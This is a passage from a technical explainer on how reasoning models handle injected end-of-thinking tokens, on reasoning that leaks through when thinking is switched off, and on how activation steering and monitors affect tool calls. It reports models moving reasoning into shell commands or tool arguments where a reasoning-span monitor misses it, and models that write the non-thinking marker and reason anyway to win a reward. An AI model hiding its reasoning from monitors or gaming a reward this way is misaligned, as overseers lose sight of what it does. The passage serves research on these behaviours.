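The third clue is where the final answers appear. The prompt included an instruction to box the final answer with a standard typesetting command. Without early exit, the models often wrote one boxed answer just before closing their reasoning and another at the end of the reply. In the affected early-exit replies, no boxed answer came before the injected token, but on MATH-500 with DEER, the larger DeepSeek model wrote one immediately before the regenerated token in 93 percent of cases. The regenerated token thus appeared where the model would normally have ended its reasoning.

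The evidence is thin for the smallest model, which produced only 19 affected replies, most with little text before the regenerated token. Its low regeneration rate is also misleading, because a model can keep reasoning in its reply without writing another end-of-thinking token. With DEER, 29 of its replies contained "Wait". None of these contained another end-of-thinking token, and 20 ran until they hit the length limit.

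### Attention to the injected token

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models gave the injected token too little weight. As a model computes each new token, its attention heads score every earlier position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that determine how much each position contributes. The researchers added a constant α to the score of the injected token's position I, for every later position i:

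s′(i, I) = s(i, I) + α, for all i > I

They did this in every head of every layer. The arithmetic is the same as for logit bias, but it changes attention weights instead of the probabilities of output tokens. With α = 4, an attention weight of 0.01 becomes about 0.36. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks, with α = 4 for the larger DeepSeek model and α = 2 for the others.

| Model | Exit method | Regeneration rate, before and after bias | Accuracy, before and after bias |
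|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DEER | 2.2% → 0.1% | 42.5% → 48.0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DynaSoR | 2.5% → 0.0% | 43.2% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | DEER | 1.3% → 0.2% | 82.9% → 82.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | DynaSoR | 2.8% → 1.5% | 73.3% → 74.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | DEER | 16.3% → 3.8% | 73.3% → 75.1% |
| R1-Distill-14B | DynaSoR | 28.4% → 13.0% | 74.0% → 70.0% |
| QwQ-32B | DEER | 33.9% → 28.0% | 83.2% → 81.1% |
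| QwQ-32B | DynaSoR | 22.8% → 14.8% | 84.2% → 80.3% |

The effect depended on which token attention was biased towards. Choosing the opening tag or a token ten places before the exit did not clearly reduce regeneration, and choosing the token just before the exit made it more frequent. This is evidence that attention to the injected token plays a causal role, at least in the DeepSeek models. QwQ-32B responded much less to the biasing. It also wrote another end-of-thinking token in 60 percent of replies that began with an empty reasoning span, so Koh and colleagues attribute much of its behaviour to a pattern learned in training.

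The bias lowered accuracy on some of the replies it was meant to fix. Accuracy fell from 91.9 to 79.8 percent on the 99 MATH-500 questions where the larger DeepSeek model had regenerated the token with DEER, and from 84.1 to 68.2 percent on 44 such GSM8K questions. It stayed the same on the few from AMC and AIME. Average accuracy still rose because the other replies improved. The most likely explanation is that the exit had come too early and the continued reasoning was supplying steps the model needed.

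Simpler changes to the same DEER runs help separate the token from the behaviour. Masking the end-of-thinking token throughout the reply brought the regeneration rate to zero by construction, but average reply length grew from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens and accuracy fell from 73.3 to 69.4 percent. Injecting the token twice reduced the rate to 4.4 percent without changing accuracy. The most effective change was adding a sentence before the token to announce the final answer, which lowered the rate to 0.1 percent and cut replies to 444 tokens, with an accuracy of 74.6 percent.

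Injecting an end-of-thinking token therefore reliably closes the reasoning span for software that parses the output, and in most of these tests the model then gave its answer. It doesn't ensure that the reasoning is complete or that the model will stop reasoning. Both depend on where the token is injected, and the surrounding text can matter as much as the token itself. All four models date from the first half of 2025, and rates differed tenfold between two models of the same size, so these rates are a poor basis for predicting what a newer model will do.

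## Reasoning that continues when thinking is switched off

Early-exit methods inject the end-of-thinking token partway through the reasoning. Thinking-off mode inserts it before the model has written anything. Developers use this mode to get faster, cheaper answers from a reasoning model. The parser then finds an empty reasoning span, but the model may still do much of the same reasoning in its reply. Researchers call this thinking leakage.

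### How the switch works

A hybrid model can reply with or without thinking. Qwen3 users can switch thinking off by typing "/no_think" in the message or by using the chat-template setting described earlier. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows that Qwen trained its models on examples where "/no_think" is followed by a reply with an empty reasoning block, so the model learns to write the empty block itself. The chat-template setting prefills that block instead. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) confirms that the prompts for the two modes are otherwise the same.

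The empty thinking block has four tokens: the opening tag, a double line break, the closing tag and another double line break. It doesn't disable any part of the model, and the thinking and non-thinking modes use the same weights. Qwen first trained its flagship models to reason, then fine-tuned them on a mix of replies with and without thinking. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes from the flagship models.

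Developers can also improvise a way to switch off thinking in a model that has no setting for it. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes prefilling the reasoning block with a fake thought, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and then closing the block.

The block can influence the rest of the reply only through attention. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention each head gave the block in three Qwen3 models. About 90 percent of heads gave it less than 1 percent of their attention, while five to seven heads in each model gave it at least 10 percent. The researchers then cut off attention to the block's four tokens in the 5 percent of heads that attended to them most, which in Qwen3-8B means 58 of 1,152. This closed 72 percent of the gap between the model's next-token probabilities with thinking off and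 with thinking on. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads closed 3 percent. The test used recorded replies, so it measured the model's predictions, not what it would have written. Still, the result suggests that the off switch depends on a small group of heads continuing to attend to four tokens, and later training can weaken that dependence.

### How much reasoning remains

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B, with thinking on and off, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode. The paper also counted reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" across all replies. The table shows the results for AIME 2024.

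| Model and mode | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Reflection words in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 63.3% | 11,394 | 12,184 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |

Switching thinking off removed nearly all the reflection words and about two thirds of the text. The replies were still more than twice as long as the older model's. Length alone is not clear evidence of continued thinking, because a direct solution to a competition problem can take many steps and Qwen3-8B is better at math.

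The researchers also had another model, gpt-oss-20b, classify replies from three Qwen3 models. It labeled 92 to 100 percent of the replies written with thinking off as containing reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the category included any chain of reasoning in the visible reply, and the paper's sample question explicitly asks the model to reason step by step.

Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Wang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen2.5 base model, one only on direct answers and the other on a mixture of direct answers and long reasoning. On MATH-500, the first copy averaged 430 tokens and wrote no reflection words. The mixed copy, with thinking off, averaged 2,971 tokens and wrote 64,622 reflection words in total. It was also more accurate, scoring 77 percent compared with 53. On the harder AIME problems, however, the mixed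 copy averaged only 854 tokens and wrote one reflection word, so the amount of leaked reasoning doesn't simply increase with difficulty.

Training on more data in a different order reduced the problem. The best recipe tested trained the model on reasoning first, then mixed in direct answers. On MATH-500, it cut thinking-off replies from 1,086 to 586 tokens and reflection words from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy stayed at about 63 percent. This comparison can't separate the effects of data amount and training order, because the recipe changed both.

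### Separate weights for each mode

If leakage comes from sharing weights, giving each mode its own weights should reduce it. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes each token's representation separately. Every layer gets two of these networks, one per mode, and the modes share everything else, including the layer's attention component. The last control phrase in the prompt selects which mode's networks are used for the whole reply. During training, each network learns only from examples of its own mode.

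On AIME 2024 with thinking off, the split version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.35 reflection words and 4,101 tokens per reply, compared with 6.01 and 8,665 for an ordinary version trained on the same data. The split version scored 45 percent and the ordinary version 35 percent. With thinking on, both scored about 60 percent.

Replies of 4,101 tokens are still long for a mode meant to answer directly. The shared attention may be one reason, since in ordinary Qwen3 models attention heads carry the signal from the empty block.

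The paper's figures also show that reflection words are an unreliable measure on their own. With thinking off, the released Qwen3-4B wrote only 0.17 reflection words per reply, fewer than the split model, but its replies averaged 12,506 tokens. The group's 2025 paper reported 4,636 tokens for the same model, mode and competition. Different length limits could explain the difference, which makes lengths from different experiments hard to compare.

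### Why training brings the reasoning back

Developers sometimes train a hybrid model further with thinking off, hoping to improve its direct answers. Zhu and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Its average reply grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and reflection words rose from 1.3 to 13 per reply. The original model scored 0.74 with thinking on, so the training had recovered a good part of an ability the model already had in that mode.

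The reward depended only on the final answer. To find out why it favoured reasoning, the researchers examined the training method, GRPO, which samples several replies to a question and compares them. Each reply i receives an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If one of five replies is correct, that reply has an advantage of +1.79 and each wrong reply has an advantage of −0.45. Training then makes replies with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

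Zhu and colleagues scored how much each reply resembled thinking by comparing the probability that the original model gave the text with thinking on and with thinking off. Within groups, correct replies resembled thinking more often than wrong ones, by 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points. A single training step moved the model's activations towards thinking mode by 0.75 percent of the distance between the modes. When the researchers shuffled the advantages within each group, the activations moved slightly the other way. The effect of one step is small, but training repeats it many times, so rewarding correct answers can bring reasoning back even if the developer never rewards reasoning.

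A reward tied to the non-thinking marker can make a model more likely to reason after writing it. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) discusses models that choose their own mode and receive a higher reward for a correct answer without thinking. Such a model can learn to write the marker, reason anyway and still get the higher reward. A fixed length limit detects this poorly, because a low limit flags almost every non-thinking reply to a hard question and a high limit misses reasoning on easy ones.

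### Steering between the modes

Longer replies and higher accuracy could both result from some other improvement. *Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) tested for a causal link by changing models' activations as they wrote. It studied Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, another hybrid model, on 120 competition problems, with 16 replies per problem.

For each model, they averaged the activations at layer 20 over text that the original model had written in each mode. The difference between the averages is the leakage direction:

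v = h̄(thinking on) − h̄(thinking off)

They then measured the drift d, which is how far training had moved the model's thinking-off activations along v. On this scale, the original model is at 0 with thinking off and at 1 with thinking on. Two interventions followed, both with thinking off:

- Steering adds the direction to the original model's activations at every generated token: h ← h + αv. It tests whether the shift is enough to raise accuracy without training.
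- Counter-steering subtracts the acquired drift from a trained model: h ← h − dv. It tests whether the trained model's gain depends on the shift.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, using its best version trained with GRPO.

| Model and intervention | Accuracy | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original, thinking off | 0.178 | 4,268 |
| Original, thinking off, steered with α = 2 | 0.451 | 14,587 |
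| Trained, thinking off | 0.472 | 9,293 |
| Trained, thinking off, counter-steered | 0.349 | 6,991 |
| Original, thinking on | 0.557 | 17,782 |

Steering reproduced 93 percent of the training gain without changing any weights, although it needed much longer replies to do so. Counter-steering removed part of the gain. Liu and Honavar define the leakage ratio as the accuracy lost through counter-steering divided by the accuracy gained in training:

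λ = (0.472 − 0.349) / (0.472 − 0.178) ≈ 0.42

This ratio ranged from 42 to 79 percent across the nine trained versions that had both improved and drifted clearly towards thinking. Versions trained with GRPO were mostly near 50 percent, and those fine-tuned on written reasoning were near 60.

Several controls suggest that the specific direction matters. Subtracting a random direction from the trained Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy only from 0.472 to 0.455. Two other trained versions had lost accuracy and drifted away from thinking. Applying the same formula to them added the leakage direction instead of removing it, and their accuracy rose slightly.

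In the version with the 79 percent ratio, the intervention also raised the share of replies with heavy repetition from 4.8 to 28.2 percent, so that ratio is less reliable than the other figures. Among replies that ended normally, 91 percent of the accuracy loss remained, so repetition is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

Zhu and colleagues used a different intervention on their own trained Qwen3-8B. As the model generated text, they replaced the eight activation dimensions that best separated the two modes, in nearly every layer, with the values the original model computed for the same tokens. Accuracy fell from 0.411 to 0.244, a loss of 75 percent of the training gain. Replacing only the most important dimension removed 22 percent of the gain, and replacing eight random dimensions had almost no effect.

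Estimates of the share of these gains caused by leakage therefore run from 22 to 75 percent for GRPO-trained versions of Qwen3-8B, depending on the method and the training run. Zhu and colleagues had only 180 replies per condition, and both studies tested only competition mathematics. The studies are strong evidence that leakage causes a substantial part of the gains, but they don't establish exactly how much. The rest isn't necessarily new ability, because reasoning could also leak along directions that the researchers didn't change.

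### Closing a block that was never opened

The original Qwen3-8B did not write the end-of-thinking token in any of 1,260 replies with thinking off. This is what one would expect, since the template has already closed the block. Zhu and colleagues found that exaggerating the effect of training could bring the token back. If W₀ stands for the original weights and ΔW for the change made by training, they ran models with weights

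W = W₀ + cΔW

Setting c to 1 gives the trained model. Higher values push the weights further in the same direction without any more training.

| Scaling factor c | Accuracy | Replies with an end-of-thinking token | Replies that finished within 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 6% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 19% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 51% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 54% | 59% |
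| 5 | 0.42 | 41% | 34% |

Across all the scaling experiments, 443 replies from the scaled models contained the end-of-thinking token without the opening tag. Each contained it exactly once, at a median of 91 percent of the way through the reply, compared with 92 percent in ordinary thinking mode. The text after it most often began with "To solve the problem, we are given", which is also the most common start of a final answer with thinking on. These tokens appeared without any software interrupting the model's reasoning, unlike the regenerated tokens that followed a forced ending.

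The reward didn't depend on this token, so its return was a side effect of training. This suggests training restored some of the structure of thinking mode as well as longer, more careful answers. Accuracy never exceeded the 0.74 that the original model scored with thinking on, which is consistent with this explanation.

The scaled models were made to probe what training changed, and nobody deployed them. Zhu and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and note that high values of c take the model far outside its training conditions. The 6 and 51 percent figures therefore aren't estimates of how often a real model will write a stray token. The trained model itself wrote none in 180 replies, which, by the earlier formula for clean samples, is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.7 percent.

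### Leaks in deployed models

A similar problem can affect Google's hosted models. According to Google Cloud's documentation, setting the thinking budget to 0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash stops the service from returning thoughts, but reasoning-style text might still appear in the output. Some of Google's open Gemma 4 models have a smaller fault. When thinking is off, they can start a reply with the stray label "thought", which a function in vLLM's *gemma4 utils* removes.

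Giga, a company that sells AI customer-service agents, published a more detailed account in *Teaching a language model to stop thinking out loud* (2026). All the figures are Giga's own data about its product. Giga ran the GLM-5.2 model with thinking off because customers expect quick replies. The model put its reasoning into the reply in about 1 percent of conversations, compared with about 0.03 percent for GPT-5.2, which Giga had used earlier. In one reconstructed example, a customer asks to speak to a person, and the reply goes over the transfer policy before addressing the customer.

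The leak rate varied widely between situations. When Giga replayed one point in a conversation 40 times, the model leaked in 26 of the replays. Leaks clustered where the model had to decide something, such as whether to transfer a caller or whether it had reached voicemail.

Prompting worked well for situations that Giga had already identified. Telling the model exactly what to say when offering a transfer lowered the leak rate at that point from 21 percent to zero in 96 replays. Pairs of wrong and right example replies also helped, but simply telling the model never to narrate its reasoning made little difference. Some changes backfired. After Giga titled a section of the prompt "Everything you write goes to the user", leaks rose from 3 to 10 in 96 replays.

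Prompting did not solve the general problem. Fixing one decision point often left a leak at a neighbouring one. On a suite of 29 test cases, all the changes together cut the share of simulated conversations with a leak from 2.8 to 0.9 percent, and further versions of the prompt did not reduce it any more.

In a small test, leaks occurred in 15 of 29 replays with thinking off and in none of 36 with it on. This supports Giga's explanation that the model was doing its usual reasoning in the only place left for it. But thinking added one to four seconds before replies that involved a decision, which was too slow for live conversations.

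Giga also tried putting a fixed thought in the empty block, much like the fake thought described earlier. This stopped leaks that seemed habitual. But when the model had to classify an unusual voicemail message, it still narrated its reasoning in 2 of 30 attempts and wrote malformed tool calls in 3. Neither happened in 30 attempts with real reasoning.

Fine-tuning worked best. Giga used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. In each of the 3,526 pairs, the preferred reply was clean and the rejected one contained leaked reasoning. Plain DPO can meet its training objective by making both replies less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further, so Giga added a term that kept the clean reply likely.

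The company then replayed 44,986 turns from real conversations. The base model leaked 111 times and the fine-tuned model not at all. If the turns were independent, zero leaks would put the true rate below about one in 15,000 for similar conversations. A separate test on leak-prone situations still produced some leaks, mostly English clauses in Spanish conversations.

Reply quality fell slightly after fine-tuning. An automated judge rated 5.9 percent of the fine-tuned model's replies as substantively worse than the replies customers had originally received, compared with 4.6 percent for the base model. Some of this difference is expected because the base model wrote the original replies. On ordinary turns, the fine-tuned model's choices matched those made with thinking enabled about as often as before training. Training removed the narration, but there is no sign that it gave the model the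 benefits of reasoning before it answers.

### Thoughts in a shell command

*What Is Reasoning* reports that older models with thinking disabled also sometimes reasoned inside calls to a shell tool, which runs commands on a computer. They used a command that prints text and sent the output to /dev/null, which discards it. The command had no effect on the computer, but writing it gave the model extra tokens to work through the problem.

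This is one developer's observation, and it gives no model names or count, so it shows only that the behaviour is possible. *What Is Reasoning* also describes how a custom tool named "think" can lead models to write some of their reasoning into its arguments, but only when their built-in thinking is off. Blocking the token that opens a reasoning span would not prevent either behaviour, because the model writes these thoughts as ordinary text inside a valid tool call. A monitor that reads only the reasoning span would miss them, but the command log would still contain the full text.

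## How a model decides to call a tool

Tool calls let a model search the web, edit files or send email, so a mistaken call can have effects that a mistaken sentence does not. Developers can forbid calls reliably, require them on some models, and limit which tools a call may name. No setting ensures that a call is right, and early warnings of wrong calls are still weak.

### One token or several

In some formats, one token determines whether the model calls a tool or answers directly. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B starts a tool call with the tool-call token and a direct answer with an ordinary word. Under greedy sampling, it opens with a call exactly when the tool-call token has the highest score at the first step. A developer who has the scores can tell which it will do before it writes anything.

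Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, use this to measure how strongly a model tends towards a call on a question q:

s(q) = log p(t* | x(q))

Here x(q) is the whole prompt, including the question, and t* is the tool-call token. The measure needs only one pass through the model and ranks questions well. It misses calls that follow introductory text, so the researchers generate full replies when they need actual call rates.

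Other formats spread the decision over more text. A model with thinking on may decide in its reasoning whether to call a tool, and gpt-oss writes the function's name in ordinary tokens, as in the weather example. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) uses a format in which the model writes a heading before each block of reasoning or tool use. The researchers intervene at the "###" that starts the heading, because the decision doesn't happen at a dedicated tool-call token.

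### Settings that force or forbid a call

OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic's *Define tools* describe nearly the same settings.

| Developer's choice | OpenAI's setting | Anthropic's setting |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides | auto | auto |
| At least one call | required | any |
| A call to one particular tool | the function's name | tool, plus its name |
| No calls | none | none |

OpenAI also accepts a list of allowed tools, which narrows the choice without changing the tool descriptions in the prompt.

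Anthropic forces a tool call by prefilling the start of the model's message, so the model writes no explanation or thinking before the call, even if the prompt asks for an explanation. Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, reject forced calls with an error but still accept "auto", which lets the model decide, and "none", which prevents calls. For Fable 5.1, which has the same restriction, Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* advises developers to name the tool in an instruction, which does not guarantee a call, and to turn on strict mode, a form of constrained decoding that makes the arguments fit their schema.

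### One verb changes the decision

An agent's prompt contains hundreds of tokens of role instructions, tool descriptions and formatting rules, any of which could affect whether the model calls a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) isolated this decision by changing only one verb in the prompt. They gave Qwen3-8B coding tasks and a tool for writing files. The model made a tool call when the prompt began "Save the function body in solve.py", but responded with text when "Save" was replaced with "Explore".

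The researchers used five verbs that ask for action, such as "write" and "build", and five that ask for analysis, such as "discuss" and "review". They kept 500 pairs in which the verb changed the first token as intended, using 300 for the analysis and 200 for testing. Because they kept only these pairs, the data can't be used to estimate how often such verbs change the decision in ordinary use.

To find where the model represents the decision, the researchers used activation patching:

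1. They ran the model on the action prompt and stored its activations.
2. They ran it on the analysis prompt, but replaced the activation at one layer and one position with the stored one.
3. They let the remaining layers finish and checked whether the tool-call token now had the highest score.

Replacing the activation worked at the verb's position in earlier layers and, in later layers, at the last position of the prompt, where the model computes its first output token. At layer 24 of 36, replacing it at that last position produced a tool call on all 200 test prompts.

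The average difference between the two activations at this point is the tool-call vector:

μ = (1/300) Σᵢ [hᵢ(action) − hᵢ(analysis)]

Adding μ to the activation produced a call on every analysis prompt in the test set, and subtracting it removed the call from every action prompt. The vector also moved the token's average score about as far as changing the verb did, raising it from 25.1 to 32.5 when added and lowering it from 32.3 to 24.8 when subtracted. In a separate control with other pairs, a random vector of the same length produced calls on 18.7 percent of analysis prompts, so merely disturbing the activations can account for a small part of the effect.

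### Steering calls in long sessions

The vector from the coding prompts also worked for web searches, database queries and email. After the researchers adjusted its length for each area, it flipped the decision in all 300 new pairs.

Gong and colleagues ran a harder test on long agent sessions, using customer-service conversations from the τ²-Bench benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, these had 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. They applied the vector at the next point where the model had to choose between calling a tool and writing text. Each model had its own vector, and the table shows how often applying it changed the choice.

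| Model | Calls suppressed by subtracting | Calls induced by adding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 45.0% |

For Qwen3-8B, a random vector of the same length suppressed 1.5 percent of calls and induced none. The direction clearly matters, but at this strength it doesn't reliably control whether the model calls a tool. Adding the vector rarely induced a call even in Qwen3.5-4B, whose vector came from conversations in the same benchmark. The test also covered only the first token of each reply, so it didn't measure whether an induced call named a sensible tool or had valid arguments.

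Chen and colleagues found a similar direction in another way. They ranked a few thousand questions by s(q) and subtracted the average activation for the lowest-ranked questions from the average for the highest-ranked. They then added a multiple α of this difference at every position, not just the last one. With α = −2, none of their five models called a tool. With α = +2, four of them, including gpt-oss-20b, called one on every question, and Qwen3-4B's call rate rose from 7 to 82 percent. These tests used short, single questions, and models may be easier to steer on those than in long sessions.

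Qwen3-4B mostly still chose sensible tools when steered. At α = +2, all its calls on factual questions went to the search tool, and 99 percent of its calls on arithmetic problems went to the calculator. Stronger steering produced malformed calls, and under strong steering Gemma and gpt-oss also called tools that didn't exist.

Both methods require access to the model's activations, which customers of hosted models don't have. Whoever runs the model could use these methods to add or suppress tool calls without changing the prompt, and a monitor that reads only the transcript would find no sign of the intervention.

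### The pull of the format template

The prompt can make a tool call likely before the user asks for any action. Gong and colleagues replaced the verb in the user's request with a neutral one, such as "consider" or "handle", and measured the tool-call token's average probability at the first step. It was 0.85, compared with 0.004 when the request was for analysis. They then removed parts of the prompt. The format template in the table is the part that specifies how to write a tool call and includes the marker that opens one.

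| Parts of the prompt before the request | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description, format template | 0.8486 | 0.0038 |
| Role instructions, tool description | 0.0000006 | below 0.00000001 |
| Role instructions, format template | 0.9521 | 0.4108 |
| Format template only | 1.0000 | 0.9952 |

Without the format template, the model almost never starts its response with the tool-call token. It may lack the information to choose the right marker, so this result doesn't rule out an attempt to call a tool in some other form. With only the format template, the model starts a call almost every time, even though the prompt describes no tool. Adding the tool description makes the decision depend much more on the request. Filler text of the same length produces part of this effect, so some of it comes from the description's length.

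The tendency to call a tool also depends on whether the message contains a task. Empty messages and unrelated questions led to no calls, and a task without a verb led to calls 32.3 percent of the time.

These results suggest that action verbs mostly leave the model's existing tendency to call a tool unchanged, and that analysis verbs suppress it. To test this, the researchers broke the model's computations in layers 20 to 23 into 655,360 features and disabled the five that most strongly suppressed calls. The call rate on analysis prompts rose from 0 to 25.5 percent, which supports the explanation, although most of the suppression remained. In all seven models, features that were more active on analysis prompts contributed more to the difference between the two kinds of prompt than features that were more active on action prompts.

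### Calling too often

A strong tendency to call tools would lead to unnecessary calls, which several studies have found. Anthropic's *Claude Cookbook* warns that Claude can call tools too readily under "auto" and recommends a detailed prompt. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested six Qwen3 and Llama models on tasks from easy arithmetic to questions about invented facts that no model could know. Without instructions on how much to use tools, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

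Prompts gave only coarse control. An instruction to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Describing tools as expensive reduced calls, but often on tasks that needed them. For a Qwen3-4B model, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call saved per task. The same prompt reduced Llama-3.3-70B's calls with almost no loss of accuracy.

Asking models to reason about whether they needed a tool helped on some easy tasks but broke tool use in both Llama models. The Llama models wrote that they would call a tool but never produced a valid call. Accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1 to 47.9 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model. A monitor that took these statements as evidence of calls would have recorded calls the models never made.

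Sun and colleagues got better results by training a small classifier on the model's activations to predict whether it needed a tool. Their software then prefilled the reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Tool calls fell by 38 percent and accuracy by 1.7 percent. Customers can't use this method with Claude Fable 5.1 and some other hosted models, which don't accept prefills.

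*To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on When2Call, a benchmark that includes requests where calling a tool is a mistake. In one example, the user asks for music without naming a song, and the model calls Spotify instead of asking which one. The models did well when a call was appropriate and much worse when it wasn't, so their overall accuracy was only 55 to 70 percent.

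To explain this, the researchers identified features associated with calling and with not calling. They took the difference m between the average activations of the two groups and fitted

P(call) = σ(βm + β₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the balance of features alone mattered, β₀ would be zero and equal activations would give a 50 percent chance of a call. In every model, β₀ was positive, so the features against calling had to be stronger than those for it before the chance fell to 50 percent.

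However, the two groups may affect the decision by different amounts, so equal average activations don't necessarily mean equal evidence. The effect of shifting the activations to cancel β₀ is more convincing than the fitted value of β₀. In five of the six models, the shift raised accuracy on requests that needed no call by 4 to 17 percentage points, with little loss on requests that did need one.

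Some models call tools too rarely. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B almost never searched for obscure facts and answered only 29 percent of those questions correctly. Steering it towards calls raised this to 56 percent, at about 1.1 searches per question. In a different paper also titled *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe people, places and other entities, with web search available. One Mistral model never searched and a small Llama model always did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 searched 32 percent of the time and scored 0.85, the same as without searching. The best choices in hindsight would have scored 0.94, though lucky answers inflate that figure. How often a model calls tools therefore depends on the prompt, the tools and the task as well as the model, so the rate in one setup poorly predicts the rate in another.

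### Which tool the call names

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tried to read and change a model's choice of tool before the model wrote it. For each tool, they averaged the model's activations at the end of two or three example requests. They then predicted that the model would choose the tool whose average was closest to its activation on a new request. These predictions may reflect only the topic of the request, because a separate text encoder with no access to the model's activations was about as accurate.

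Steering is a better test of cause. Here it meant subtracting one tool's average activation from another's and adding part of the difference to the model's activation. Across eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78 percent of 210 tool pairs. Without steering, the models named that tool at most 1 percent of the time.

The method often failed when tool names began with the same token, because steering at the last layer changes only the scores for the first token the model writes. A weather request steered towards "get_news" still produced "get_weather". Steering between "send_email" and "send_message" never worked, and on a set of real tools with shared prefixes the success rate was 23 to 37 percent. Developers can more reliably make the model call a particular tool by using a tool-choice setting, where the model supports one, or by offering no other tool.

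### Warning of a wrong call

Wu, Wang and colleagues also used the tool averages to rank calls by their risk of being wrong. When a request is almost equally close to two tools, the model is more likely to pick the wrong one. They measured how well this works with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong call gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one:

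AUROC = P(risk of wrong call > risk of correct call)

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every wrong call ranks above every correct one. On a standard function-calling benchmark, the new method's values ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 across the four models tested. The margin between the two most likely first tokens did worse, at 0.56 to 0.61. Comparing the probabilities of the full tool names worked about as well as the new method but took much longer.

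An AUROC of 0.78 is less useful when errors are rare. Gemma 3 12B made 13 wrong calls and 483 correct ones. With this AUROC, a wrong call ranks on average behind about 22 percent of the correct calls, so a reviewer working down the list would check about 106 correct calls before reaching it. The estimates are also uncertain, because each model made only 13 to 61 errors. The study did not set a threshold for blocking calls.

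A monitor has more information if it waits until the model has written the call. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained classifiers on activations from the function's name, its arguments and the closing bracket. These classifiers run too late to prevent the tool-call token, but they can stop the software from running the tool. They classified 73 to 86 percent of calls correctly, depending on the model. Running the same request three times and comparing the calls was correct 93.5 to 95 percent of the time, but took more computation.

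Healy and colleagues also describe "tool bypass", in which a model makes up a tool's result instead of calling the tool, as with the invented search results in the JSON experiment. A classifier that reads the tokens of a call has nothing to examine in that case.

### Whether a call will help

Even a call with the right tool and valid arguments can be unnecessary or harmful. Wu, Lee and colleagues distinguish need from usefulness. A model needs a tool if its answer without one isn't good enough. The usefulness of a call is the difference it makes to the score:

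Δ = score with the tool − score without it

In a test of gpt-oss-120b with web search on 500 questions, searching improved the answer on 44 percent of the 350 questions where the model needed help. It made the answer worse on 32 percent of the 150 questions the model could already answer well.

A model's activations contain a good deal of information about whether it needs a tool. Sun and colleagues' classifier used these activations to predict which tasks a model would fail without tools, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. It remained accurate within each difficulty level, so it was not simply separating easy tasks from hard ones.

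The usefulness of a tool call is harder to predict than the need for one. Wu, Lee and colleagues trained classifiers for both. The classifiers for need generally beat the models' own statements about whether they needed help, but those for usefulness brought only small, inconsistent gains. Usefulness also depends on what the tool returns, and the activations before a search can't contain its results.

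## When a model stops writing

If a model never samples a stop token, the software keeps generating text until it reaches a length limit.

### The chance of stopping at each step

Let hₜ be the probability that the model writes a stop token at step t, given that it has not written one before. The probability that a reply continues past step n is

S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

If hₜ is always 0.01, the average length is 1/0.01 = 100 tokens, counting the stop token. About 37 percent of replies pass 100 tokens and 0.7 percent pass 500. S(n) shrinks towards zero, so every reply ends eventually.

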